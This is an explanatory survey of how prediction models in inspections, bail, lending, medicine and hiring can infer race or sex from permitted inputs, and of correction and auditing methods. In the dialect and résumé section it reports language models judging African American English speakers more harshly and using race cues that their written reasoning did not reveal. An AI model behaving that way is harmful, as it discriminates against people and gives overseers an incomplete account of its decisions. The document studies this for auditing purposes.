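City health departments can't inspect every restaurant often, so some have tried to predict where they will find violations. Altenburger and Ho (2019), in *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, found that using consumer data for this purpose can disproportionately harm Asian restaurants. If diners are quicker to complain about dirt in an Asian restaurant, for example, inspectors who follow online reviews will visit Asian restaurants more often than conditions in their kitchens justify. In a shorter piece, Ho and Altenburger argue that "private bias should not find a backdoor to public enforcement."

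They also tested Pope and Sydnor's correction and found that it may work poorly when the groups have very different distributions of a predictor. The correction relies on comparing Asian restaurants with others that have similar reviews. If there are hardly any such pairs, the model has to extrapolate beyond the data.

In a hypothetical city with equal numbers of four kinds of restaurant, Asian and other restaurants fail inspections equally often, but diners complain far more about the Asian ones.

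| Restaurants | Complaints per 100 reviews | Real failure rate | Predicted from complaints alone | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 0 | 10% | 12% | 0% |
| Other | 10 | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Asian | 20 | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Asian | 30 | 20% | 18% | 30% |

Within each group, every extra complaint goes with a failure rate 1 point higher. A model that includes the group gives complaints a weight of 1 and subtracts 20 points for Asian restaurants, which offsets their harsher reviews. The correction keeps the weight of 1 but spreads the 20-point deduction evenly over all restaurants. The average gap between the groups' predictions therefore grows from 4 points to 20, although their actual failure rates are the same.

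The corrected figures also depend on predictions for kinds of restaurant that don't appear in the data. For a restaurant with 25 complaints, the model averages a predicted failure rate of 15 per cent if it is Asian and 35 per cent if it isn't, which gives 25 per cent. But no non-Asian restaurant in the city has more than 10 complaints, so the 35 per cent comes from extending a straight line beyond the data. If the failure rate for non-Asian restaurants levelled off at 20 per cent instead, which would fit the inspection records equally well, the average would be 17.5 per cent.

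Altenburger and Ho found that common machine-learning techniques make the problem worse. One likely reason is that flexible models differ in how they continue a pattern beyond the data. For instance, a decision tree holds the last value constant, while other methods may continue a curve steeply upwards. A health department should therefore check how far the groups overlap on each predictor before relying on this correction.

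### Bail scores without race

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, reject the sorting of predictors altogether. They reviewed eight prediction tools that American police, courts and parole boards use. None used race, and all used criminal history. Six left out education, employment or both, in some cases because of their link with race. Yang and Dobbie found no principle for excluding job history but keeping arrests, since both correlate with race. They agree with Altenburger and Ho that many variables that seem socially acceptable are closely tied to race, so they treat every correlate of race as suspect.

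They tested the consequences on 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, involving 180,887 Black and white men whom judges had released before trial. The model predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date, the only risk New York judges could lawfully consider when setting bail. Its eleven inputs resemble those of the Public Safety Assessment, a common American bail score, and include age, the current charge, past convictions and earlier missed court dates.

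All eleven were correlated with race, so a court that banned every correlate of race would have no variables left for prediction. For example, black defendants averaged 2.3 misdemeanour convictions and white defendants 1.1, while 4 per cent of black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants faced a drunk-driving charge.

Yet leaving race out of the model barely changes most of the weights. The table gives some of them in percentage points of risk.

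| Input | Race in the model | Race left out |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more years of age | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| Drunk-driving charge | −6.4 | −7.2 |
| Violent felony charge | −5.6 | −5.4 |
| Each earlier missed court date | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Being Black | 3.5 | – |

Yang and Dobbie see these shifts as evidence that race contaminates even uncontroversial inputs. Nearly all the shifts are statistically significant, but with a quarter of a million cases, even very small shifts will be. Apart from the weight on drunk driving, no weight changes by more than about 0.2 points.

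The shifts are small because the proxy effect equals race's own weight, here 3.5 points, multiplied by the strength of the link between race and the input. Even the weight on a yes-or-no input that revealed race perfectly could shift by only 3.5 points. The weight on drunk driving moves by 0.8, which implies that a man facing that charge is roughly 23 percentage points less likely to be Black than an otherwise similar man (0.8 ÷ 3.5). In the invented example Yang and Dobbie use to explain the problem, being Black adds 33 points to the risk, and leaving race out raises the weight on a criminal record from 54 points to 71. The example makes proxy effects look much larger than they are in New York.

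### Who gets released

Yang and Dobbie propose two corrected models. The first is Pope and Sydnor's correction, with race as the only attribute averaged out.

The second model sets the weights using only the 63,880 cases with white defendants, then applies them to everyone. It does this because biased policing may have distorted the records of Black men, so white men's records may be a better guide to how past crime relates to future risk. Several weights change a great deal. Ten more years of age lowers the risk by 1.2 points instead of 2.6, and a drug charge lowers it by only 0.2 instead of 3.8.

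They then simulated a court that releases either the 50 or the 70 per cent of defendants with the lowest scores. About 76 per cent of all defendants were Black.

| Model | Black share of those released, releasing 50% | Black share, releasing 70% | Missed court, releasing 50% | Missed court, releasing 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 63.61% | 69.01% | 8.35% | 10.13% |
| Race left out | 69.49% | 71.83% | 8.38% | 10.20% |
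| Average race for everyone | 70.40% | 72.20% | 8.40% | 10.23% |
| Weights from white defendants | 70.29% | 71.75% | 8.42% | 10.29% |

Most of the change comes from leaving out race, which raises the Black share by 5.9 points when the court releases half the defendants. The first correction adds another 0.9 points. Yang and Dobbie estimate that, across the city, this would have freed about 3,500 more Black defendants over the five years. Since the total number released stays the same, about as many white defendants would have stayed in jail. The correction adds less as courts become more lenient, and only 0.05 points when they release 90 per cent of defendants.

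The loss of accuracy is tiny. If the city had released half of all defendants, the first correction would have led to 76 more missed appearances than leaving race out. Fagan would have decision-makers choose the less discriminatory of two models that predict equally well. Under that approach, at least, a court that kept the uncorrected score would struggle to show that it needed that score.

The second correction is less reliable. When the court releases 70 per cent of defendants, slightly fewer Black men go free under this correction than under the model that leaves out race. Part of the reason may be that the correction raises the weight on each earlier missed court date from 2.4 points to 2.8, and Black defendants average 1.9 missed dates, against 0.9 for white defendants.

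Changing the weights also does not correct the record. If policing leaves one man with three convictions for conduct that would have left another with one, the model still multiplies the weight on convictions by three. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge this and say they know of no systematic way to deal with it.

### Defendants who would have behaved alike

A newer method is meant to correct the inputs themselves. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) ask whether an input differs between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released, a difference called a conditional input disparity. If Black men who would stay out of trouble have more convictions than white men who would too, a score based on convictions will overstate those Black men's risk.

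When a score is a weighted sum of inputs, the disparities add up in a simple way:

Δ = Σ Γₖβₖ

Γₖ is the conditional disparity in input k, and βₖ is the weight on that input. Δ is the resulting difference in average score between Black and white defendants with the same true outcome.

Suppose a score uses only convictions and drunk-driving charges. Among men with the same outcome, Black men average 0.4 more convictions and are 10 percentage points less likely to face a drunk-driving charge. Each conviction adds 5 points to the score, and a drunk-driving charge subtracts 6.

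- Convictions: 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 points
- Drunk driving: −0.10 × −6 = 0.6 points
- Total disparity: Δ = 2.6 points

A drunk-driving charge lowers the score, and fewer Black men have one, so it adds to the disparity. If the charge raised the score by 6 points instead, it would offset part of the disparity from convictions, and the total disparity would be 1.4.

To remove the disparity, the analyst subtracts each Γₖ from the inputs of Black defendants. A Black man with three convictions then counts as having 2.6, and his drunk-driving variable, which is 1 if he has that charge and 0 otherwise, rises by 0.10. Any linear model fitted to the adjusted inputs has no disparity, whatever its weights.

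Nobody knows how the detained defendants, 28 per cent of the total, would have behaved if released. As in their study of the judges' own decisions, Arnold and colleagues rely on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges and extrapolate from the most lenient ones. They need the overall rate of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. This time they also need to know how misconduct varies with race and with each input, so they repeat the extrapolation for each.

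For felony convictions, for example, they extend the trend in the share of each judge's released defendants who have such a conviction and then misbehave. Some New York judges release 85 per cent or more of defendants, so the trend doesn't have to be extended very far, but the result still depends on it continuing.

Arnold and colleagues applied the method to twelve inputs in New York cases from the same five years. All twelve differed between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, though the evidence was weaker for drug charges. Nearly all of them raised Black defendants' scores. A conventional score, which left out race and was trained only on released defendants, was 2.5 percentage points (8 per cent) higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same potential. The corrected score removed this disparity and had a mean squared error 12.1 per cent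 lower.

Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch", but it combines the effects of two separate corrections. Adjusting only for the unseen outcomes of detained defendants cut the error by about 12.5 per cent and hardly changed the disparity. Removing the disparity then increased the error slightly, similar to the small loss of accuracy that Yang and Dobbie found. A court that cared only about accuracy could therefore make the first correction and skip the second.

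The method can also work without random assignment. When Arnold and colleagues built the corrected model from released defendants alone, the remaining disparity was small and statistically insignificant. A bank that doesn't randomly assign applicants to loan officers could therefore use it, but shouldn't expect the same gain in accuracy.

The measure depends on an accurate record of misconduct. If the police arrest Black men for conduct that they overlook in white men, a Black man and a white man with the same recorded misconduct haven't behaved in the same way. Arnold and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which depend much less on policing.

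### Two tests of a suspect input

Yang and Dobbie test whether an input is correlated with race, while Arnold and colleagues test whether it is still correlated with race among people with the same outcome. Suppose 40 per cent of Black defendants and 20 per cent of white defendants would miss court, and each defendant's file records earlier missed dates and whether the defendant gave a phone number.

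| Input | Group | Share among those who would miss court | Share among those who would attend | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier missed date | Black | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Earlier missed date | White | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| No phone number | Black | 40% | 10% | 22% |
| No phone number | White | 70% | 10% | 22% |

Earlier missed court dates are suspect under Yang and Dobbie's test because Black defendants are more likely to have one. They are harmless under the other test because this difference comes entirely from how many people in each group would miss court again. A missing phone number passes Yang and Dobbie's test because it is equally common in both groups. It fails the other test because, among defendants who would miss court, white defendants are much more likely to have given no number.

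The second test is more useful for choosing inputs, since almost no variable in real files would pass the first. But it can also flag a legitimate variable as suspect. Suppose that young people miss court more often, that a 20-year-old is equally risky in either group, and that one group is younger on average. Among people who would attend court, members of that group will also tend to be younger, so age will have a conditional disparity. The correction would then give different scores to two equally risky 20-year-olds from different groups. Grossman and colleagues' objection to the bail study, that a judge can look discriminatory merely because the groups differ in their mix of risks, applies here too.

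The two tests also lead to different remedies. Yang and Dobbie call every correlate of race suspect, but their first correction is one that Johnson and colleagues reserve for legitimate variables. It corrects the weight on earlier missed dates but leaves the 10-point difference between the groups in place, and Yang and Dobbie don't consider the resulting gap in scores unwarranted. Arnold and colleagues would also leave earlier missed dates alone, but they would adjust the phone number. Johnson and colleagues' correction for suspect variables would subtract the whole 10 points, even though the Black defendants in this example do miss court more often.

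### Using race to remove its influence

All these methods need data on race, so they can be challenged as disparate treatment themselves. Yang and Dobbie's first model uses race only to set the weights, and they argue that this isn't the kind of racial classification that equal protection forbids. They compare it to census questions about race and police descriptions of suspects, which courts have allowed. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, whom they quote, disagree and say that this first step "explicitly discriminates" to prevent the effects of discrimination.

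Arnold and colleagues adjust the inputs, which is harder to defend in court because three convictions then count as 2.6 for a Black man and as 3 for a white man. They call their models' legal standing unclear. A conventional score may create liability for disparate impact, and the corrected one for disparate treatment.

Yang and Dobbie cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) as a warning about correcting results by race. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate would have been immediately eligible for promotion. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. A city that sets weights before anyone takes an exam is in a better position, since it takes no result away from anyone. But Yang and Dobbie wrote three years before the Court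 ended race-based college admissions, and their argument may be harder to win now.

The case for letting a model use race is strongest when an input is biased. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) gives the example of applicants from one group whose college grades are better than their recommendation letters would suggest. It points out that only a model that includes group membership can detect this pattern and raise their predicted performance.

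Machine learning complicates the defence that race affects only the weights. The legal scholar Talia Gillis tried the first correction with a lasso regression, which drops inputs that add little. It kept race in some samples of training data and dropped it in others, so the correction was inconsistent. Yang and Dobbie reply that an analyst can first remove the part of every input that race predicts, then train the model on only the adjusted inputs. That may make the results more stable, but scoring a new defendant would require knowing his race, and two defendants with the same record but different races could get different scores. Grabowicz and colleagues' method avoids both problems by averaging a finished model's predictions over race, though it can still suffer from the extrapolation problem.

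### Group-blind corrections

To make groups' results more equal, some computer scientists use the protected attribute when training a model but not when scoring people. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call such methods disparate learning processes. They show that when other facts are correlated with the group, the model still treats the groups differently, but indirectly. When those facts only partly reveal group membership, the model also discriminates among members of the same group. For the same reduction in disparity, it generally loses more accuracy than a method that openly uses group membership.

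*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) illustrates this with university admissions. A group-blind model can admit men and women at equal rates by favouring applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in subfields such as machine learning. This helps a man in human-computer interaction and hurts a woman in machine learning, even though she has already entered a field with few women. The paper warns that the resulting incentives could amplify the injustice that the correction was meant to address.

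Arnold and colleagues include an alternative of this type, which leaves the inputs unadjusted and finds the most accurate weights that make Δ zero. In the example with two inputs, 0.4 times the weight on convictions must equal 0.10 times the weight on drunk driving, so the drunk-driving weight must be four times the other and have the same sign. Unless it ignores both inputs, the model must either raise a man's score for a drunk-driving charge, even though the charge predicts better behaviour, or lower his score for each conviction. In the first case, a constraint meant to make the score fair to Black defendants would give a worse score to a Black man facing that charge. A score with twelve inputs has more room to adjust the weights, and in New York this version was about as accurate as the others.

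The objection is weaker against Pope and Sydnor's correction, which doesn't aim at equal results. It can reorder people within a group, but it does so by restoring the weight each variable had when race was in the model.

### When a person makes the final decision

Judges and loan officers often see a score and then make the decision themselves. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) argues that in such cases, leaving the protected attribute out of the score can fail to reduce disparities and can even increase them.

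Suppose an evaluator believes that women score 10 points lower than men on a test, when the real difference is 2. Learning the average score for both sexes combined can correct her estimate of how people do in general, but not her belief about the gap between men and women, so she goes on rating women 10 points lower. Learning separate averages for men and women would move her towards the true difference. A computer making the decisions would rate men and women equally if given the joint average, and women 2 points lower if given the separate averages.

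Gillis and colleagues tested this with 1,241 online participants, who made 14,248 guesses about how well people had done on a short maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, sex and education, along with an average score for earlier test-takers. For some participants this average combined men and women, and for others it covered only the test-taker's own sex. In the population the test-takers came from, women did better than men. Participants who saw combined averages still rated women lower on average, but among those who saw separate averages the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

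This seems to reflect participants misjudging how education and age relate to maths scores for each sex, rather than open prejudice against women. When Gillis and colleagues compared men and women with the same mix of ages and education, participants given the combined averages rated the sexes about equally. Separate averages raised the ratings of women, which brought those ratings closer to the real scores but widened the gap between the sexes. The separate averages therefore narrow or widen the gap depending on whether the analyst controls for age and education.

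The experiment only tested leaving out sex, but a judge could undo the corrections for proxy effects in the same way. In the New York data, Black defendants were 3.5 points more likely to miss court than white defendants with similar records. A judge who believes the difference is 15 points could add that much to a corrected score, and she could not tell from the score that she was wrong.

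## Experiments on what permitted inputs reveal

A score that leaves out race can still depend on it if the remaining inputs reveal it. To measure how much they reveal, an analyst can train a model to predict race from the permitted inputs alone. The analyst trains the model on some of the people whose race is on record and tests it on the rest.

### Guessing the group from a loan file

Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, used mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. Each file has more than 40 variables, most of them the kind that lenders have long used. Gillis predicted two attributes that American credit law protects, age (above or below the local median) and marital status, each from the rest of the file.

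A common measure of accuracy is the area under the curve, or AUC. For age, it is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen older applicant than to a randomly chosen younger one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Gillis obtained 0.84 for age and 0.90 for marital status.

A file can reveal this much even if no single variable does. Suppose two groups are equally large, and each of many yes-or-no facts is true of 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other. If the facts are independent of one another within each group, an analyst who goes by the majority of them will guess correctly this often:

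| Facts combined | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

Each fact has a correlation of only 0.2 with the group, so a regulator who banned every input with a correlation above 0.3 would leave all 101 facts in the model. Real facts overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly than this, but modern lenders may have thousands of them.

Inputs can jointly reveal the group even when none of them is correlated with it individually. Suppose half of each group lives in the city and half in the country. In s−, the city residents rent and the country residents own their homes, while members of s+ do the reverse. Neither location nor home ownership alone predicts the group, but together they determine everyone's group.

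Gillis also compared ordinary loan variables with zip codes as predictors of whether a borrower is Black, and concluded that the loan variables were better. But the reported AUCs are 0.79 for the loan variables and 0.86 for the zip codes, which would mean the opposite. Swapped labels may explain the conflict. Either way, the loan variables identify Black borrowers much better than chance.

### Finding the part of a model that acts as a proxy

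A high AUC shows that a model could use information about the group, but an analyst has to examine the model itself to find out whether it does. For example, a bank may hold every applicant's first name, which reveals sex quite well, and give it no weight in the score.

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, provide a method for models that add up weighted inputs:

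Ŷ = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

They define a component P as any part of this sum. It can include each term in full, in part or not at all, so each α below lies between 0 and 1:

P = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ

A component is a proxy for the protected attribute Z if it passes a threshold on both of these measures:

association = Cov(P, Z)² ÷ (Var(P) × Var(Z))

influence = Var(P) ÷ Var(Ŷ)

Association is the squared correlation between the component and the attribute, and influence compares the component's variance with that of the whole prediction.

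Suppose a credit score is the sum of two unrelated terms, debt with a variance of 9 and address with a variance of 1. Debt has no association with group membership, but address has an association of 0.6. The address term has an influence of 0.1, so a tenth of the variation in scores comes from something strongly associated with group membership. The association of the whole score is only 0.06, which might look harmless.

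A model has infinitely many components, so the analyst can't check them one at a time. Yeom and colleagues treat each variable as an arrow whose length reflects its variance. The narrower the angle between two arrows, the stronger the correlation. They search for the longest component within a narrow cone around the protected attribute. The exact search sometimes fails. A simpler version may flag components that aren't proxies but never misses one that is, and it ran in less than a second on their data.

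One experiment applied the method to a model that predicts violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 social and economic variables, none of which measures race directly. The variable most closely associated with a community's racial make-up had an association of 0.73 with it. A component combining 58 variables had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. These figures describe whole communities, and averages over thousands of residents usually correlate more strongly than facts about individuals, so a lender should expect lower figures.

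Another component in that model had an influence of 14.5, because other terms cancelled most of its effect. The definition seems too broad here. A model that adds ten times one measure of poverty and subtracts nine times a nearly identical one contains two very influential proxies by this definition, yet it relies on poverty about as much as a model that uses one such measure with a weight of one.

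### Exempting a justified variable

Some associations are acceptable, so Yeom and colleagues let the analyst exempt one variable, such as prior convictions in a model of future crime. A proxy is excused if it meets two conditions. It must stop being a proxy when the analyst removes the exempt variable from it, and its association with the protected attribute must not be much higher than that of the exempt variable. The second condition addresses combinations such as home ownership and location, in which a variable that is harmless alone makes another reveal far more about the protected attribute.

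This exemption needs no causal graph, unlike the resolving variables of Kilbertus and colleagues, because every association with the protected attribute counts as suspect until the analyst excuses it.

They applied it to the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago's police used to score people's risk of shooting someone or being shot. They had no access to the model, so they approximated it with a linear model of its eight inputs, using records of 290,085 Black and white people. The linear model accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in scores.

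The proxies for race were weak. Components with an association of at least 0.02 had an influence of up to 0.23, but those with an association of at least 0.05 had an influence below 0.01. Gang membership was the input most closely tied to race, and when it was exempted, no remaining proxy had an association above 0.033.

The exemption is justified only if the reason for it is sound. Gang membership plausibly raises a person's risk of being in a shooting, but the police decide whom to record as a gang member. If officers apply the label more readily to Black men than to white men who behave the same way, exempting the label would excuse bias that the search should find.

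### Height as a stand-in for strength

*Algorithmic Accountability*, by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, sets out an input accountability test that examines inputs before they enter a model. The test comes from *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which women challenged a prison's minimum height and weight for guards. The prison argued that the job required strength. The US Supreme Court accepted that strength could be a lawful aim, but rejected height and weight as measures of it because the prison had not shown how closely they matched the strength the job needed.

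Bartlett and colleagues imagine twelve applicants for a job that requires a strength of 60 out of 100. Four of the six men and two of the six women are strong enough. The table shows how many would pass each of three tests.

| Test | Strong men | Weak men | Strong women | Weak women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum height | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Perfect strength exam | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
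| Muscle mass | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 4 |

Height is correlated with strength, but when it is used to measure strength, all the errors favour men. A perfect strength exam also passes more men than women, which is acceptable because the difference comes from strength itself.

Bartlett and colleagues would also allow the muscle-mass test, because it wrongly fails one man and one woman and wrongly passes one of each. This argument is less convincing given that the test fails half of the strong women but only a quarter of the strong men. That difference is too small to detect in a group of twelve, but the same rates would be a serious disparity among twelve thousand people.

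To apply the test to real data, the prison measures the height and strength of its current guards and fits a regression:

height = a + b × strength + ε

Here ε is the part of a guard's height that strength does not explain. If ε is correlated with sex, height fails the test and the prison may not use it. Suppose men are 12 centimetres taller than equally strong women. Because the regression leaves out sex, the weight on strength absorbs some of that gap, but men still have a higher ε on average. The correlation disappears only if equally strong men and women are equally tall.

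This closely resembles the conditional input disparity that Arnold and colleagues measured in New York bail records, with strength in place of misconduct. They adjusted the inputs that failed, but Bartlett and colleagues would exclude them, because adjusting height by sex would itself treat men and women differently. Bartlett and colleagues accept that exclusion loses some accuracy and expect it to push employers towards better measures.

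The test depends on a target that accurately measures what it is meant to measure. Bartlett and colleagues discuss a health insurer's algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to measure how sick they were. Care for Black patients had cost less than care for equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. An input that predicts cost well could pass a test against cost and still be badly biased as a measure of illness.

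An employer can also set the requirement too high. If the prison requires a strength of 80 when the job needs 60, a perfect strength exam passes the input accountability test, but three men and no women qualify.

Very large datasets create the opposite problem, because even a trivial correlation becomes statistically significant in them. A company with more data could fail a test that a smaller rival passes with the same input. Bartlett and colleagues therefore suggest adjusting the significance threshold to the sample size.

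The most serious objection is that useful inputs may fail the test. Gillis doubts that even traditional credit variables would pass, and if they failed, lenders might be unable to set individual prices. If one group earns more on average, income will probably fail a test against recorded repayment for the same reason that age did in the bail example, even if income affects repayment in the same way in both groups.

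### Removing inputs from a mortgage model

Gillis tested what happens when a lender removes suspect inputs. The Boston files record lenders' decisions but not defaults, so she simulated defaults by modelling which applications lenders had rejected and scaling the results to match published default rates. She then trained a machine-learning model on 2,000 of these borrowers and used it to predict the default risk of 2,000 others.

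The model still rated minority borrowers as riskier on average when race was not among its inputs. Gillis then removed the ten variables most correlated with race, which narrowed the gap in predicted risk between the median white and minority borrower but did not close it. The gap narrowed partly because a model with fewer inputs gives everyone more similar predictions.

These simulations show that deleting the obvious correlates of race doesn't make a model's results equal, but not that the model reconstructed race. The remaining gap could reflect differences in income or debt that matter to repayment, or unfair rejections by the original lenders, which the simulated defaults would reproduce.

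A lender could instead use only a short list of approved variables. When Gillis limited the model to a few traditional ones, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, its predictions became less accurate. She argues that such a list could also harm the people it is meant to help. About 11 per cent of American adults have no credit record, and newer kinds of data may be their only way to show that they are good borrowers.

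Deleting race can widen the gap in predicted risk between groups. In another of her simulations, ability is equally common in every group and lowers the risk of default, but the lender sees only whether a borrower went to college. Colleges have discriminated against minority applicants, so many able ones never attended. A model without race predicts that they are risky. A model with race weights college attendance differently for each group, which makes the predicted risks more similar.

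Gillis concludes that regulators should run a lender's finished pricing rule on a common set of hypothetical borrowers and compare the prices, instead of inspecting inputs one by one. Regulators then don't have to define a proxy, but they must still decide which borrowers count as similar, and that raises the same dispute over which variables are legitimate.

### Race in X-rays and clinical notes

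All these methods assume that the inputs come as a list. A chest X-ray is a grid of brightness values, with no column for education or address. Yet in *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained models that identified patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists can't do, with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99.

The researchers looked for an ordinary explanation of how the models recognised race and didn't find one. Body mass index predicted race barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached only 0.61. The models still recognised race in images filtered so heavily that people could no longer make out the anatomy.

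Lotter (2024) later explained part of this in *Acquisition Parameters Influence AI Recognition of Race in Chest X-rays*, finding that the way hospitals take and process the images affects what a model predicts about race. Correcting for those differences reduced a known tendency of diagnostic models to miss disease in underserved patients. Imaging settings that seem purely technical can act as suspect covariates.

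In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-world Generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that diagnostic models relied on demographic information as a shortcut when classifying disease. Developers could remove the resulting fairness gaps at the hospitals that supplied the training data, but the correction did not reliably work at other hospitals. Models that encoded less demographic information were often fairer in these new settings.

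Adam and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, found the same problem in doctors' and nurses' notes. After they removed explicit mentions of race, models could still identify the patient's race, although human experts could not do so accurately from the same text. Hospital staff checking the redacted notes would therefore have missed the information about race that the models detected. In a simulation, models trained on the redacted notes also reproduced existing racial bias in treatment decisions.

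### Dialect and résumés

*AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models react to how a person writes. The models were given texts in African American English and Standard American English, with no mention of race, and asked to judge the writers. They assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they convicted speakers of African American English in 68.7 per cent of cases, compared with 62.1 per cent for speakers of Standard American English. The rates for death sentences were 27.7 and 22.8 per cent, respectively.

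The models in that study, which included GPT-4, are now several generations old. When the researchers explicitly named the racial group, the newer of these models described Black people in quite positive terms. Training had apparently taught them to avoid open prejudice without removing their response to dialect. An auditor who used only prompts that named race would have missed that response.

That pattern is not universal. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui et al., 2025) found bias against dialect speakers in every model tested, both in descriptions and in decisions. But explicitly labelling someone a dialect speaker increased the bias more than the dialect itself did. Developers may have trained their models to be careful about race but not about regional speech.

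In hiring, the direction of the bias can change too. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to screen résumés. In simple tests, the models treated groups about equally when told not to discriminate. Once the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a demand to accept only the top tenth of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

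Removing names did not solve the problem, because the models also inferred race from cues such as the candidate's college. Their written reasoning showed no sign of this. Yu and colleagues (2026) likewise found direct effects of race or sex in most of the résumés that stated neither. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so an employer would need to repeat the tests on the model it plans to use.

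Sorting variables into legitimate and suspect ones fails here because a document has no fixed variables. A college's name may reveal both a candidate's race and the quality of their training. A sentence shows both how well someone explains an idea and how people speak where they grew up. The X-ray pixels that show a diseased lung may also help reveal the patient's race. An employer can delete a word, but the remaining words may carry the same information.

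One alternative is to change the whole document in a controlled way, as the dialect researchers did, and see whether the decision changes. Another is to examine the model's internal calculations, where Karvonen and Marks found directions that correspond to race and sex. Neutralising these directions usually reduced the gap in interview rates to less than 1 per cent, and always to less than 2.5 per cent, with little loss of performance. The method resembles the search by Yeom and colleagues for an influential component, but it works on the model's internal values instead of its inputs. A company renting a commercial model normally doesn't have access to those values.

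### Whether better prediction leads to proxies

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that models will find proxies because they are trained to predict accurately. A learning program searches for anything that predicts the target, without a theory of why it does. If a protected trait helps to predict insurance claims and no permitted input captures the reason, leaving out the trait makes the predictions worse, and any combination of inputs that reveals the trait improves them again. Training therefore selects such combinations, even though nobody intends it.

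Banning obvious proxies doesn't remove this advantage. If the insurer deletes zip codes, the program can use a less intuitive substitute, and more data will make more substitutes available. The greater accuracy that attracts insurers to machine learning therefore also makes the ban less effective.

The argument doesn't cover every unequal result. In Prince and Schwarcz's own version of the Facebook example, the group campaigns for African Americans to have access to tests for a genetic cancer risk. Charging its members more for life insurance burdens Black applicants, but membership is probably not a proxy for race, because it would predict claims just as well even if the insurer knew each applicant's race.

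The argument also depends on the protected trait improving predictions even when the other inputs are included. Gillis points out that if race predicts default only because it stands in for wealth, signs of wealth will improve a model's predictions, and better financial data will make race less useful. But if age directly affects future income, more data would only help the model infer age more accurately.

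The loan table indicates the size of the incentive to use a proxy. Adding group membership to a model that already uses education raises the explained share of the variation in default by only 0.8 percentage points, so even an input that identified the group perfectly could add no more than that by acting as a proxy. An input that captured half of the variation in group membership not explained by education would add 0.4 points. If data on savings fully explained the difference between the groups, a proxy would add nothing, even if the bank's file revealed every applicant's group.

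Information that can be recovered from permitted inputs therefore need not change a decision. This reply is strongest when the file is detailed and the outcome is recorded accurately, and weaker when the outcome is biased. If police arrest Black men for conduct they ignore in others, race will keep predicting arrests however much the file contains about the men's behaviour, and any input that reveals race will keep improving a model's predictions of arrest.

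Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, consider the extreme case in criminal sentencing. They define a perfect proxy as a combination of inputs that captures the whole correlation between race and recorded reoffending, so that adding race to the model would not change anyone's risk category. They argue that on some accounts of why discrimination is wrong, using such a proxy could be as wrong as using race openly.

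Their definition also covers innocent cases. In the version of the loan table where savings explain the difference between the groups, adding group membership to a model with education and savings changes no prediction, so savings would count as part of a perfect proxy. Yet savings affect repayment directly, and a bank would have good reason to use them even if both groups saved equally. An auditor who adds race and sees no change therefore can't tell whether the model has reconstructed race or doesn't need it. Trying to predict race from the inputs can sometimes settle the question, because if the inputs barely reveal race, the model can't have reconstructed it.

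## Case reports from lending and welfare systems

An auditor needs access to a deployed model and its data to find out whether it is inferring race from other variables. Companies and governments rarely provide this access until someone complains. Case reports can show how an institution classifies a variable when critics, investors and regulators disagree about it, but they can't show how common the problem is, because models that nobody investigates produce no reports. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* describes a typical way for a case to become public. Sweden's social insurance agency suspended a model for flagging benefit fraud after journalists exposed it in November 2024 and the data protection authority intervened in June 2025.

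### Upstart and the applicant's college

Upstart runs an American lending platform whose model predicts default and early repayment from more than 1,500 variables. One of them depends on where the applicant went to college. Upstart argues that traditional credit scores shut out many people who would repay, and that information about education helps identify them.

Until 2020 it sorted colleges into eight groups by the average admissions test score of their incoming students. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations* lists the groups, from the 999 colleges with the lowest scores to the 7 with the highest. An applicant's estimated risk therefore depended partly on other people's admissions test scores.

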